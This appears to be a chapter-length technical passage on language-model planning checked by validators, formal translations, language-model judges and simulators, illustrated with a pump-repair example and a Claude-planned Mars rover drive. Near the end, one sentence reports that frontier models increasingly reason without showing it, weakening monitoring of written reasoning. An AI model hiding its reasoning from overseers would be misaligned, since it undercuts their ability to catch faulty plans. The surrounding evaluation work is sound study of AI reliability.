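### How much the feedback helps

Stechly and colleagues also compared feedback from the same sound checkers with plain resampling. The feedback included only a notice that the answer was wrong, the first error, or a list of every error. GPT-4 received all its earlier attempts and had 15 rounds.

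| Domain | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | Resampling, 15 attempts | Resampling, 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

They concluded that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Resampling also takes less computation because the prompt stays the same length. If the prompt carries the whole history, it grows with every round, and the total text to process rises with the square of the number of rounds.

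Most of the gain from this loop comes from the validator. GPT-4 scored 42% on Blocksworld when its most common answer out of 15 was used, hardly better than with one attempt. It scored 68% when a validator chose among 15 attempts.

But the conclusion about feedback fits Blocksworld poorly, and Blocksworld is the closest of the four to ordinary planning with meaningful names. Naming the first error raised the Blocksworld score to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 attempts without feedback. A fault such as "the hand is already holding a block at step 3" points to a specific repair, whereas changing one point to fix a clash in graph colouring can easily create another clash. The pump is like Blocksworld in that a fault points to a specific repair, so I would send the first fault back. Listing every fault brought no further gain, and the later faults in a plan often follow from the first.

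The ablations by Gundawar and colleagues, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, partly agree. On Calendar Scheduling, telling the model only that its answer was wrong did consistently worse than full feedback, while reporting only the first fault did about as well. Asking for several candidates per round raised the score after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%, a bigger gain than any change to the feedback. On TravelPlanner, deleting rejected hotels from the prompt so that the model could not choose them again raised GPT-4o's score from 21% to 36%.

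### Whether models can do the checking themselves

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the validator must be external because language models can neither plan nor verify plans. Newer results bear on each of the argument's three premises.

The first concerns computing time. A language model spends the same amount of time on each token, the fragment of text it produces at one step. Kambhampati (2024) observes in the tutorial slides *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* that a model therefore answers an undecidable question as quickly as a trivial one. Real reasoning should take longer on harder problems, so the model must be guessing.

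That is a fair point about a model that answers at once, but reasoning models write out long working first. They use more tokens on harder problems, so their total computing time varies even though the time per token is constant. Kambhampati and colleagues had already argued that step-by-step prompting changes the nature of the prompt or the training. That may be true, but the changed system is the one a company deploys. When o1 appeared, members of the same group described it as an "approximate reasoner". It took 40 seconds on an average Blocksworld problem and 111 seconds on a version with random names.

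The next premise is that models retrieve plans that resemble ones they have seen. The evidence was that GPT-4's success vanished when researchers disguised the names. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, o1-preview fell from 98% to 53% with disguised names and to 37% with random strings. The drop was steep, but a model relying only on retrieval should have scored near zero, as earlier models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss under random names makes the premise even harder to defend for the best current models.

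The last premise is about verification. For a program that searches systematically, checking a plan is easier than finding one, but Kambhampati argues that this is irrelevant to a system that retrieves its answers. Early experiments supported him. In the study by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, and its score fell from 16% to 2% when it checked its own answers. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), GPT-4 solved 55 of 100 Blocksworld problems when it judged its own plans and 88 when the validator VAL judged them.

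Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got a much better result from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. They prompted the model to carry out the validator's algorithm in prose by taking each action in turn, looking up its preconditions, testing them and writing down the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, its success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it judged its own plans by majority vote over five critiques. With feedback from VAL, it reached 91.5%. With disguised names, self-critique worked as well as VAL (37.8% against 37.3%), which is hard to explain by retrieval.

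On slightly larger problems, self-critique raised the score from 56% to about 80% when the prompt included the action definitions and the procedure. The score barely changed when the prompt omitted them and just asked the model to think it through and give a verdict. Some of the early failures may therefore be due to the prompts researchers used. The improvement also depends on the model, since the smaller Gemma 2 27B showed none on Blocksworld.

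So none of the three premises holds in general for current models, and "cannot verify" was too strong even for a model from 2024. There is still a practical case for an external validator, because the two setups fail differently. With VAL deciding, the score was 91.5%, and the remaining 8.5% of problems ended without an accepted plan. The model scored 89.3% when it judged its own plans, but the remaining 10.7% included faulty plans that it had approved, which in a plant would go to the crew. Bohnet and colleagues found that such wrong approvals were the model's most frequent error.

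## Writing the rules the validator checks

A validator replays each plan against a domain model and a specification. Traditionally, an engineer who knows the plant writes both with a specialist who knows the notation. Their time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to translate ordinary text into formal rules. Any mistake in the translation then becomes part of the standard that every plan has to meet.

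PDDL uses two files. The domain file describes the actions and is reused for every job, while the problem file gives the objects, initial state and goal of one job. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) describes a sensible division of labour from video-game testing. An expert writes the domain model once, the game supplies the initial state, and a language model translates only the goal from a tester's sentence. A plant could do the same, with its control system reporting the valve positions.

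### Three notations

| Notation | What it describes | A line from the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL | actions and problems | `(:action open-casing :precondition (stopped) :effect (casing-open))` |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | how states may follow one another | `G (casing_open -> (inlet_closed & outlet_closed & drained))` |
| SMT-LIB | constraints for a solver | `(assert (=> casing_open (and inlet_closed outlet_closed drained)))` |

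The PDDL line allows the casing to be opened once the pump has stopped. In LTL, G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the LTL line requires both valves to be closed and the pump drained whenever the casing is open. The SMT-LIB line applies the same condition to a single state, and a solver checks whether a given set of facts can satisfy it.

The LTL formula is stricter than the site's written rule. Read literally, the rule restricts only the moment when the crew opens the casing, while the formula must hold for as long as the casing stays open. A plan that opened the casing properly and then reopened the inlet while a fitter's hands were inside the pump would satisfy the written rule but violate the formula. The site surely meant the stricter version, but both versions are valid LTL, so a syntax check can't show which one a translator should write.

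### Leaving the planning to a solver

A classical planner can find the plan once a problem is in formal notation, so the language model only has to translate the problem into that notation. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) leave the model even less to translate. Their system answers requests by calling software tools, such as a weather forecast. A program with fixed rules turns the tool catalogue into a domain model, in which a tool's required inputs become preconditions and its outputs become effects. The language model writes only the goals, one per requested result, and a search program finds the shortest plan. On four benchmarks, this system beat an ordinary tool-calling agent by up to 28.9 points. Having a language model write the plans instead lowered scores by up to 16.8 points.

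The domain model in this system records that a latitude is available, but not which city it belongs to. A plan for forecasts in Paris and Nice therefore includes only one city lookup, and a language model has to add the other during execution. After each forecast, a language model also judges whether it was for the right city. Shrestha and colleagues point out that a check after the call cannot undo an action taken on the wrong target. A maintenance system built on the same abstraction might record that somebody had closed an inlet valve, but not on which pump.

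### Reusable plans with probabilistic guarantees

A language model can also write a program that chooses actions in many situations. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) tests this mainly on grid maps, where a robot must visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15, so no fixed list of moves is certain to work.

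The researchers wrote the domain model themselves as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They also set the requirements. For example, $P_{\geq 0.8}[F\ at_2]$ means that the robot must eventually reach the second goal with probability at least 0.8.

The language model writes an ordered list of rules, and the robot follows the first one that allows at least one move. For example, one rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal, doesn't hit a wall or the obstacle, doesn't enter a goal out of turn, and can't slip into the obstacle's path. The rules can be reused on new maps because they use terms such as "closer" and "risky", which the researchers defined by hand and which apply to every map.

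Before each run, the model checker PRISM takes the new map, removes every move the rules forbid and computes the worst-case probability for each requirement. The robot may use the rules only if all the requirements hold. In the paper's running example, one requirement is a probability of at least 0.8. A stored list of rules reaches only 0.793, so the system rejects it and has the language model write another, which reaches 0.822. When a list fails, the language model receives the states where runs most often go wrong. In one case, this feedback showed that a rule allowed a downward move with a 15% risk of collision, and the language model added "not risky" to that rule.

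| Source of the rules | New random maps passed | New patterned maps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 60% |
| Decision trees, same vocabulary | 58% | 60% |
| Decision trees, no vocabulary | 1% | 0% |

The two decision-tree rows show how much the handwritten vocabulary contributes. Feedback also helped. Without it, and with the same limit on attempts, Haiku's rules passed on 77% of the random maps. On long games of Pac-Man, none of the methods produced rules that passed.

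Reusing a list also saves time. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds to generate a new one. On patterned maps of 14 by 14 squares, generating a list and reusing it took less total time than computing a new strategy for each map once there were about three maps.

Because people wrote the model and the requirements, a bad rule list could fail the check but could not lower the standard. That standard was lenient, since it required the robot to avoid the moving obstacle with a probability of only 0.7 on the way to each goal. A robot following a verified list may therefore still collide on up to 30% of the trips to a given goal. The guarantee also depends on the slip probabilities being right, as Arya and colleagues acknowledge.

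### When the language model writes everything

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had the language model write far more. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had to translate whole PlanBench problems for the model checker NuSMV, including the actions, the initial state, the goal and the plan under test. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable with a starting value. Each action becomes an update that happens only if its preconditions hold, and a counter called `stage` puts the actions in the plan's order. The goal becomes a formula such as `F casing_open`. NuSMV then searches for a run that violates the formula.

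A small choice in such a translation can change the verdict. Take the plan "close inlet, stop pump, open casing". A validator rejects it at the first step, because the crew can't close the inlet until the pump has stopped. If the translated version skips an update whose precondition isn't met, the pump stops, the casing opens and the formula holds, so NuSMV accepts the plan. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed without fully reflecting the original plan.

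| Model and method | Unusable translations | Accuracy | Bad plans accepted | Good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, through NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | about 40% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, judging directly | – | 80.4% | about 3% | 32% |
| GPT-5, through NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | about 0.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5, judging directly | – | 99.6% | about 0.5% | 0.4% |

The last two columns are derived from the study's precision and recall, which exclude the unusable translations. Both models did better when they read the plan and gave a verdict directly. The same language model had written everything NuSMV checked, so NuSMV had no independent information about the problem, and the translation added another chance for mistakes. Formal checking leaves a file that an engineer can inspect, but it offers much stronger protection when somebody other than the language model has written the actions and rules.

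### Well-formed translations and correct ones

A translation is *syntactically* correct if it follows the notation's grammar and *semantically* correct if it means what the original text meant. In their 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write syntactically correct temporal logic over 90% of the time, but that only 24.8% to 34.2% of PDDL translations on one benchmark were semantically correct. These results are for different notations, and the PDDL figures date from 2024.

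The *Planetarium* benchmark (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) gave models a domain file and an English description and asked for the problem file. To score an answer, a program turns it and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts, adds any unstated goal facts that must hold anyway, and looks for a one-to-one match between the objects, so it accepts different wordings of the same problem. A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task.

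Some of those failures were less serious than they sound. The models often gave objects types that the domain file did not define, probably because their training data included other versions of these well-known domains. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error.

Current models do much better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran sets of about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair:

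| Model | Correct without an example | Correct with one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The gap has nearly closed for small textbook problems, although 60 correct answers out of 60 are still compatible with an error rate of almost 5%. Results are less certain for problems with quantities and durations. Automatic checks accepted 93% to 100% of the two stronger models' files for these problems, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference exactly. Exact matching can reject correct files. When given no example, Opus 4.7 got the meaning right on every Planetarium problem but matched the reference exactly on only 77%. True accuracy on the problems with quantities and durations is probably well above 25%, but nobody has measured it.

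The checks in that study included a critic, a language model that compared each file with the English description. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 outputs by hand and found that the critic had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to rely on such a critic alone.

Results for temporal logic vary even more. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a system that wrote well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time and correct ones 27.8% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got 15.4% correct on the same test. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several generators write candidate formulas and uses the differences in meaning between them to guide revisions. It scored 96.4% and 100% on two strict test sets, after its researchers removed 48.43% of the benchmark data as ambiguous or inconsistent. Removing that data makes the test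 fairer, but a plant can't discard safety procedures because they are unclear.

The wording of a requirement affects how well a model translates it more than its apparent complexity does. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated most requirements almost perfectly when each phrase corresponded to one part of the formula. They repeatedly failed on a few requirements, including some that did not look especially hard.

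Some goals have no correct translation because the domain model cannot express them. This was true of half of the 90 goals that Balyo and colleagues collected. Six language models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the 90 correctly, but each wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 impossible requests. For example, a supervisor might ask for the pump to be "safe to leave overnight" when the domain model has no such fact. If the language model writes "stopped" instead, the validator receives a goal the supervisor didn't ask for.

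### A missing bypass

Even a perfect translation can leave out a hazard. Suppose operators fill the pump slowly through a bypass, a narrow pipe around the inlet valve with its own small valve. The written procedure requires the crew to close the inlet and outlet valves but doesn't mention the bypass. A faithful translator produces the domain model used so far, which also omits the bypass.

The generator then proposes "stop pump, close inlet, close outlet, drain, open casing". The validator accepts the plan because every precondition holds, the rule holds when the casing opens, and the plan reaches its goal. But in the plant, the bypass valve is open, so liquid flows around the closed inlet valve into the pump while it drains, and sprays the crew when they open the casing. A better generator would not help, because this is the best plan the model allows.

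Engineers can repair the rules by adding a fact "bypass closed", an action that makes it true, and a condition in the rule that requires it. The validator then rejects the old plan at its fifth step. The name of the fact matters too, because PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial state as false. If the fact is "bypass closed" and somebody forgets to enter it, the rule blocks the casing step until the plan closes the bypass. If the fact is "bypass open", the same omission makes the validator treat an open valve as closed. Engineers can therefore make some omissions harmless by naming the fact after the safe condition, but only if somebody has remembered to include the bypass in the rules.

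Missing vocabulary is a practical problem outside invented examples. In *NeuroSTAR*, it was the main obstacle to translating driving law.

### Company policies and mathematical proofs

Logic-bound work should suit this approach best, since a document already contains most of the rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. The customer uploads the policy document. AWS says the service then identifies key concepts, splits the text into units, translates them into logic, validates the translations and combines them into one model, which the customer can review and edit. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the finished policy contains logical rules, a list of variables and, if needed, custom types. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on financial uses, connects the service to research on translating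 text into SMT-LIB.

One of AWS's sample documents requires customers to report a misspelt name on an airline ticket by email within 24 hours of purchase. In logic, this could become

$$name\_change \rightarrow (by\_email \land hours \leq 24).$$

A chatbot that tells someone to phone three days later contradicts the rule. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service returns the reason for its verdict. A developer can use that reason to steer the chatbot towards a better answer, much as a validator's fault report guides the next plan.

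AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). "Up to" makes this a best case. The figure also covers only correct responses, and a checker that accepted everything would detect all of those, so a buyer still needs the false-acceptance rate. "Correct" here means consistent with the policy as the customer has encoded it, and AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy. The solver's reasoning may be exact, but a person or program must still translate the policy, and then each answer, into a form the solver can use.

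In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a language model turns an AI agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into rules for the agent's actions, written in Cedar, a language for access permissions. Another language model then judges whether the rules match the intent of the original texts.

Mathematics comes closest to a purely logic-bound field. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that a small trusted program called the kernel checks the proofs, and that users can export them for independent checking. De Moura gives the example of a $1,000 prize problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Alexeev and Mixon resolved. They used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof, and Lean checked it.

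The kernel establishes that a proof supports the theorem as written in Lean, which may not be the theorem its author intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for whole numbers from zero upwards, so a formula with subtraction can mean something unexpected. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows. A proof can also rely on an extra axiom that assumes the difficult part. A reader can skip the proof but has to check the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms.

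The checking software can also fail. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a short, bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic's genuine formalisation of the theorem is 13 million lines long. Nobody is likely to read all of it, so trusting it depends on the checker being sound.

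### Finding mistakes in the rules

A *round-trip test* translates the formal rules back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original text. It can reveal a dropped condition or a reversed "unless", but it would not reveal the bypass, which is missing from both versions. A language model doing the translation may also describe what a rule was supposed to do rather than what it does. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explain access policies fluently but can't reason precisely enough about what the policies mean, even when working from their own explanations.

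Another option is to translate the same text several times and have a solver compare the results. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this for medical-device software, and differences between the versions exposed ambiguity in the requirements. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the versions may all contain the same misreading.

Experts can also review the rules one by one, since they may know that a procedure is out of date or that "isolated" has a special meaning at their site. But formal rules are hard to read, and a reviewer who looks at each rule separately can miss how two of them interact. Better summaries make the rules much easier to review. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that works out exactly which requests a policy allows, has a language model simplify the description, and rejects the simplified version if it differs too much from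 the exact one. In their user study, accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39% to 93%. Even a perfect summary covers only the rules that exist, so the reviewer still has to think of the missing ones.

Tests with known-bad plans depend less on anyone's reading of the rules. An engineer takes a good plan, removes or reorders steps to make it dangerous, and confirms that the validator rejects it. For the original pump model, a short set of tests would give these results:

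| Test plan | Right verdict | Validator's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| stop, close inlet, close outlet, drain, open | accept | accept |
| stop, close inlet, close outlet, open | reject | reject |
| stop, close inlet, drain, open | reject | reject |
| stop, drain, close inlet, close outlet, open | reject | **accept** |
| the first plan, with the bypass open | reject | no way to write the test |

The fourth test exposes the fault described earlier, in which liquid runs back into the pump after draining. Such tests also catch clerical errors. If the rule refers to "casing opened" while the action sets "casing open", the rule never applies and the validator wrongly accepts the second and third plans. The good plan tests whether the validator rejects too much.

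Checking the last row requires a different source of information. Somebody has to compare the model's list of valves with the piping drawings and then walk along the pipes, since the drawings may not show a bypass that a crew added later.

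## Checkers that can be wrong: language-model judges and simulators

Some requirements never become formal rules. Whether a crew can finish before the shift ends depends on who is working, how stiff the bolts are and what else goes wrong that day. Whether the drained liquid ends up somewhere safe depends on what was already in the drain. A program can't settle these questions by looking up a few true-or-false facts, so the operator has to send them to a language-model judge, a simulator or a person.

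Robots that take requests in ordinary language are often given goals that nobody has defined formally. *PerceptTwin* (2026) describes a system that builds a simulation of a robot's surroundings and runs each plan in it. Handwritten checks catch any action whose preconditions don't hold. But if a user asks the robot to make the kitchen safe for a toddler, the simulation has no definition of "safe for a toddler" to check against. A language-model judge is therefore given the request and a text description of the simulated scene before and after the plan, including the distances between objects, but not the planner's reasoning. It assesses whether the plan did the task and whether the result fits human preferences.

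### GPT-4 as a judge

An early measurement of a judge on plans dates from 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati gave GPT-4 100 Blocksworld problems. Its first plans were valid on 40, and feedback from VAL raised the score to 88. The researchers then replaced VAL with GPT-4 itself, which read the rules, the problem and the plan, and either approved the plan or explained what was wrong. The loop stopped at the first approval or after 15 rounds. They used VAL afterwards to find out which of the final plans were valid:

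| Final plan | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Invalid | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

An operator who executed the 92 approved plans would execute 38 invalid ones, or 41%. Samani and Atkeson use the same counts to weigh the number of checks against their results. In 100 checks, the judge stops seven invalid plans and holds up one valid plan.

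The false-acceptance rate in the table, 38 out of 45 or 84%, probably makes the judge look worse than it was. The loop stopped at the first approval, so the table leaves out nearly all the bad plans that the judge caught in earlier rounds. GPT-4 wrote an average of 3.48 plans per problem, or about 348 plans, and the judge rejected about 256 of them. Nobody ran VAL on the plans from the earlier rounds. If almost all of them were invalid, the judge accepted only 13% of the bad plans it read, so the true rate is between 13% and 84%. The 41% is unaffected, because it describes the plans that came out of the loop. The judge may have caught most of the bad plans and still approved 38, because the loop kept supplying more.

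### What newer judges get right

Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to VAL on small Blocksworld problems when it checked plans action by action. Bohnet and colleagues also tested this judge on larger problems and in other domains. The gap between the last two columns shows how much the judge's mistakes cost:

| Problems | First plan correct | Gemini 1.5 Pro judges itself | VAL judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
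| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |

The judge nearly matched VAL on the easier deliveries and fell 13 points short on the larger Blocksworld problems.

GPT-5 judges plans far better than models did in 2023. When it judged plans directly in the PlanBench test by Ramani and colleagues, it accepted only about 0.5% of the bad ones. But those prompts contained every rule and relevant fact, so a validator could have checked the same plans without error. An operator needs a language-model judge for cases where the prompt can't include all of this information, and the results for those cases are weaker.

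In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied models that carry out tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. No formal model of these websites exists, so GPT-5 nano judged whether each step had worked and whether the whole task had succeeded. People who reviewed samples of its verdicts agreed with 41 of 50 on steps and 43 of 50 on final outcomes.

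*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) tested language-model judges on explanations of a plan. A conventional planner produced a 24-hour route for a lunar rover, and a language model answered the science team's questions about it. Asked how much spare time the route left, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 added that one drilling segment contributed 1.4 hours of the buffer, a number that no tool had produced. A judge has to catch unsupported figures like this one. When the two models acted as judges on a sample of 50 answers, Opus 4.8 agreed with the researchers' hand labels 87.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 50.0%.

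Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If most answers are good, a judge that approves everything will agree with people most of the time. The researchers therefore also used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. Opus 4.8 scored 0.621 and GPT-5.4 scored −0.095, slightly worse than chance. Working backwards from the Opus figures gives a $p_e$ of 68%, so much of that 87.8% came cheaply. The researchers had decided to reject any judge below 0.6. With only 50 labels, the uncertainty around 0.621 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so it isn't clear that Opus 4.8 really passed. GPT-5.4 may also have had the harder job, because in the main experiment it judged the wordier answers of Opus 4.8. Still, an operator can't assume that a frontier model will be a good judge of a new kind of question.

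In *Plan-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with people on all 200 sampled cases, but it had a much easier task. As the judge, it received the right answer along with each model's response, plus hints about acceptable variations, such as steps in a different order. This suits a benchmark but not a plant, which would need a judge only if it didn't already have the right plan.

### How many approved plans are bad

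A judge's error rates don't by themselves tell an operator how far to trust an approved plan. That also depends on how often the generator is right. Let $p$ be the share of the generator's plans that are good, $\alpha$ the judge's false-acceptance rate and $\beta$ its false-rejection rate. Of all the plans, a share $(1-p)\alpha$ are bad and accepted, and a share $p(1-\beta)$ are good and accepted. The share of accepted plans that are bad is therefore

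$$\frac{(1-p)\,\alpha}{(1-p)\,\alpha + p\,(1-\beta)}.$$

With the 2023 figures ($p = 0.55$, $\alpha = 38/45$, $\beta = 1/55$), this gives the 41% again.

Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, and it checks 1,000 plans, of which 100 are good. It accepts 95 of the good plans and 45 of the 900 bad ones. Nearly a third of the plans it accepts are bad, even though 95% of its verdicts are right. The last column of the table below uses GPT-5's approximate error rates from the PlanBench test.

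| Share of the generator's plans that are good | Bad plans among those approved, judge wrong 5% of the time | Same, with α = 0.5% and β = 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 32% | 4% |
| 1% | 84% | 33% |

Results are safer when the weaker judge checks a generator that is right 90% of the time than when the stronger judge checks one that is right 10% of the time. The same generator's accuracy can also vary by task. It may be right 90% of the time on routine pump repairs and 1% of the time on an unusual one, and the supervisor is most likely to rely on the judge for the unusual repair. A test set in which over half the plans are valid, like the one used to test GPT-5, does not show how much less safe the results become when the generator is rarely right.

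Suppose a site will tolerate one bad plan per 1,000 approved, and its judge rejects 5% of good plans. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the judge can approve up to 0.86% of the bad plans it sees. If the generator is right only 10% of the time, that limit drops to about one in 9,500. To show with 95% confidence that the judge meets the lower limit, testers would have to give it about 28,000 bad plans and find that it approved none.

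### Retrying until the judge approves

Retries are safe with a sound validator, but each one adds risk when a judge decides. Let $b = (1-p)\alpha$ be the chance that an attempt produces a bad plan and the judge accepts it, and $g = p(1-\beta)$ the chance that it produces a good plan and the judge accepts that. If attempts are independent and the loop stops at the first approval, the chance that it releases a bad plan within $k$ attempts is

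$$\frac{b}{b+g}\left(1-(1-b-g)^k\right).$$

When the task has no acceptable solution, as with the seized outlet valve, $g$ is zero and the formula shrinks to $1-(1-\alpha)^k$.

| Attempts allowed | 10% of plans good, α = β = 5% | No good plan exists, α = 5% | No good plan exists, α = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 15 | 29% | 54% | 7% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% | 22% |

If a planner makes 15 attempts at an impossible repair, a judge that catches 95% of bad plans will more likely than not let one through to the crew. Even a judge with GPT-5's false-acceptance rate will let one through in about one in 14 such cases.

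Real attempts aren't independent, so the risk can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. If the generator keeps writing the same plan, the judge will tend to keep rejecting it, and the risk grows more slowly. But the judge's objections also go into the next prompt, so the generator may produce a plan that answers them and is still wrong. Bohnet and colleagues followed their judge over ten rounds and found that wrong approvals accumulated, while wrong rejections stayed very rare. An operator who replaces a validator with a judge should therefore also lower the retry limit and send hard requests to a person sooner.

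### Faults that both models miss

The formulas assume the same false-acceptance rate for all bad plans, but a judge may be worst at detecting the faults its generator tends to make.

One reason a judge can miss a generator's error is that both work from the same information. If the written procedure omits the bypass around the inlet valve, a generator working from it will omit the bypass from the plan, and a judge reading the same procedure will not detect the omission. A more capable judge would also miss it unless it could use general knowledge of pumps to flag a possible bypass. Giving the judge information the generator didn't have, such as the piping drawings or a photograph, would help more.

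Shared training is the other cause. A step that looked right to a model when it wrote the plan is likely to look right when the same model checks it. Testers therefore need a sample of the generator's own mistakes to measure how often the judge misses them. Bad plans made by deleting steps from good ones show only how well the judge spots deleted steps.

The voting experiments by Bohnet and colleagues give a rough measure of how much one model repeats its own errors. On Blocksworld with up to seven blocks, the final score was 79.7% with one critique per plan, 84.5% with two critiques that both had to approve, and 84.6% with a majority vote of five. With VAL as the checker, the score was about 93% on similar problems, so the extra votes narrowed the gap from roughly 13 points to eight. If each critique wrongly accepted 15% of bad plans and their mistakes were independent, two critiques would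 both accept only about 2%, and most of the gap should have vanished. The critiques evidently made many of the same mistakes, which may be partly due to the study's default settings, which suppress randomness in the model's output.

Using a different company's model as the judge is a common remedy. The lunar rover study did so to reduce self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own writing highly. But models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed. The 60% figure is for benchmark questions and doesn't carry over directly to plans, but it is a good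 reason not to multiply two judges' error rates as if their errors were independent.

Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to catch such faults, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

### Simulators and a drive on Mars

A simulator computes what a plan would do, so its verdict doesn't depend on how well the plan reads. It can still accept a bad plan if it models the world wrongly. The lunar rover study shows two separate sources of error, the limited number of runs and the assumptions behind them. The planner estimated that the route would take 20.15 hours, and the researchers then simulated the drive 200 times with randomly varying speeds. In 99.5% of the runs, the rover finished within the 24-hour limit. One late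 run in 200 is compatible with a true rate of late runs of up to about 2.4%. More runs would narrow that uncertainty, but they wouldn't reveal whether the assumed speeds were too high for the actual ground. Samani and Atkeson accept a simulator as a reference only after somebody has compared its predictions with real outcomes for the property in question.

NASA used a simulator to check routes that Anthropic's language model Claude had planned for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover drove 210 metres along these routes on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody can steer it live or correct a bad command in time. According to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the model analysed orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It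 identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions.

Before sending the commands, JPL's engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a broader check that also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. The number of variables is weak evidence of how many hazards the check could have caught, because a simulation can track that many quantities inside the rover and still miss a patch of soft sand that isn't on its map.

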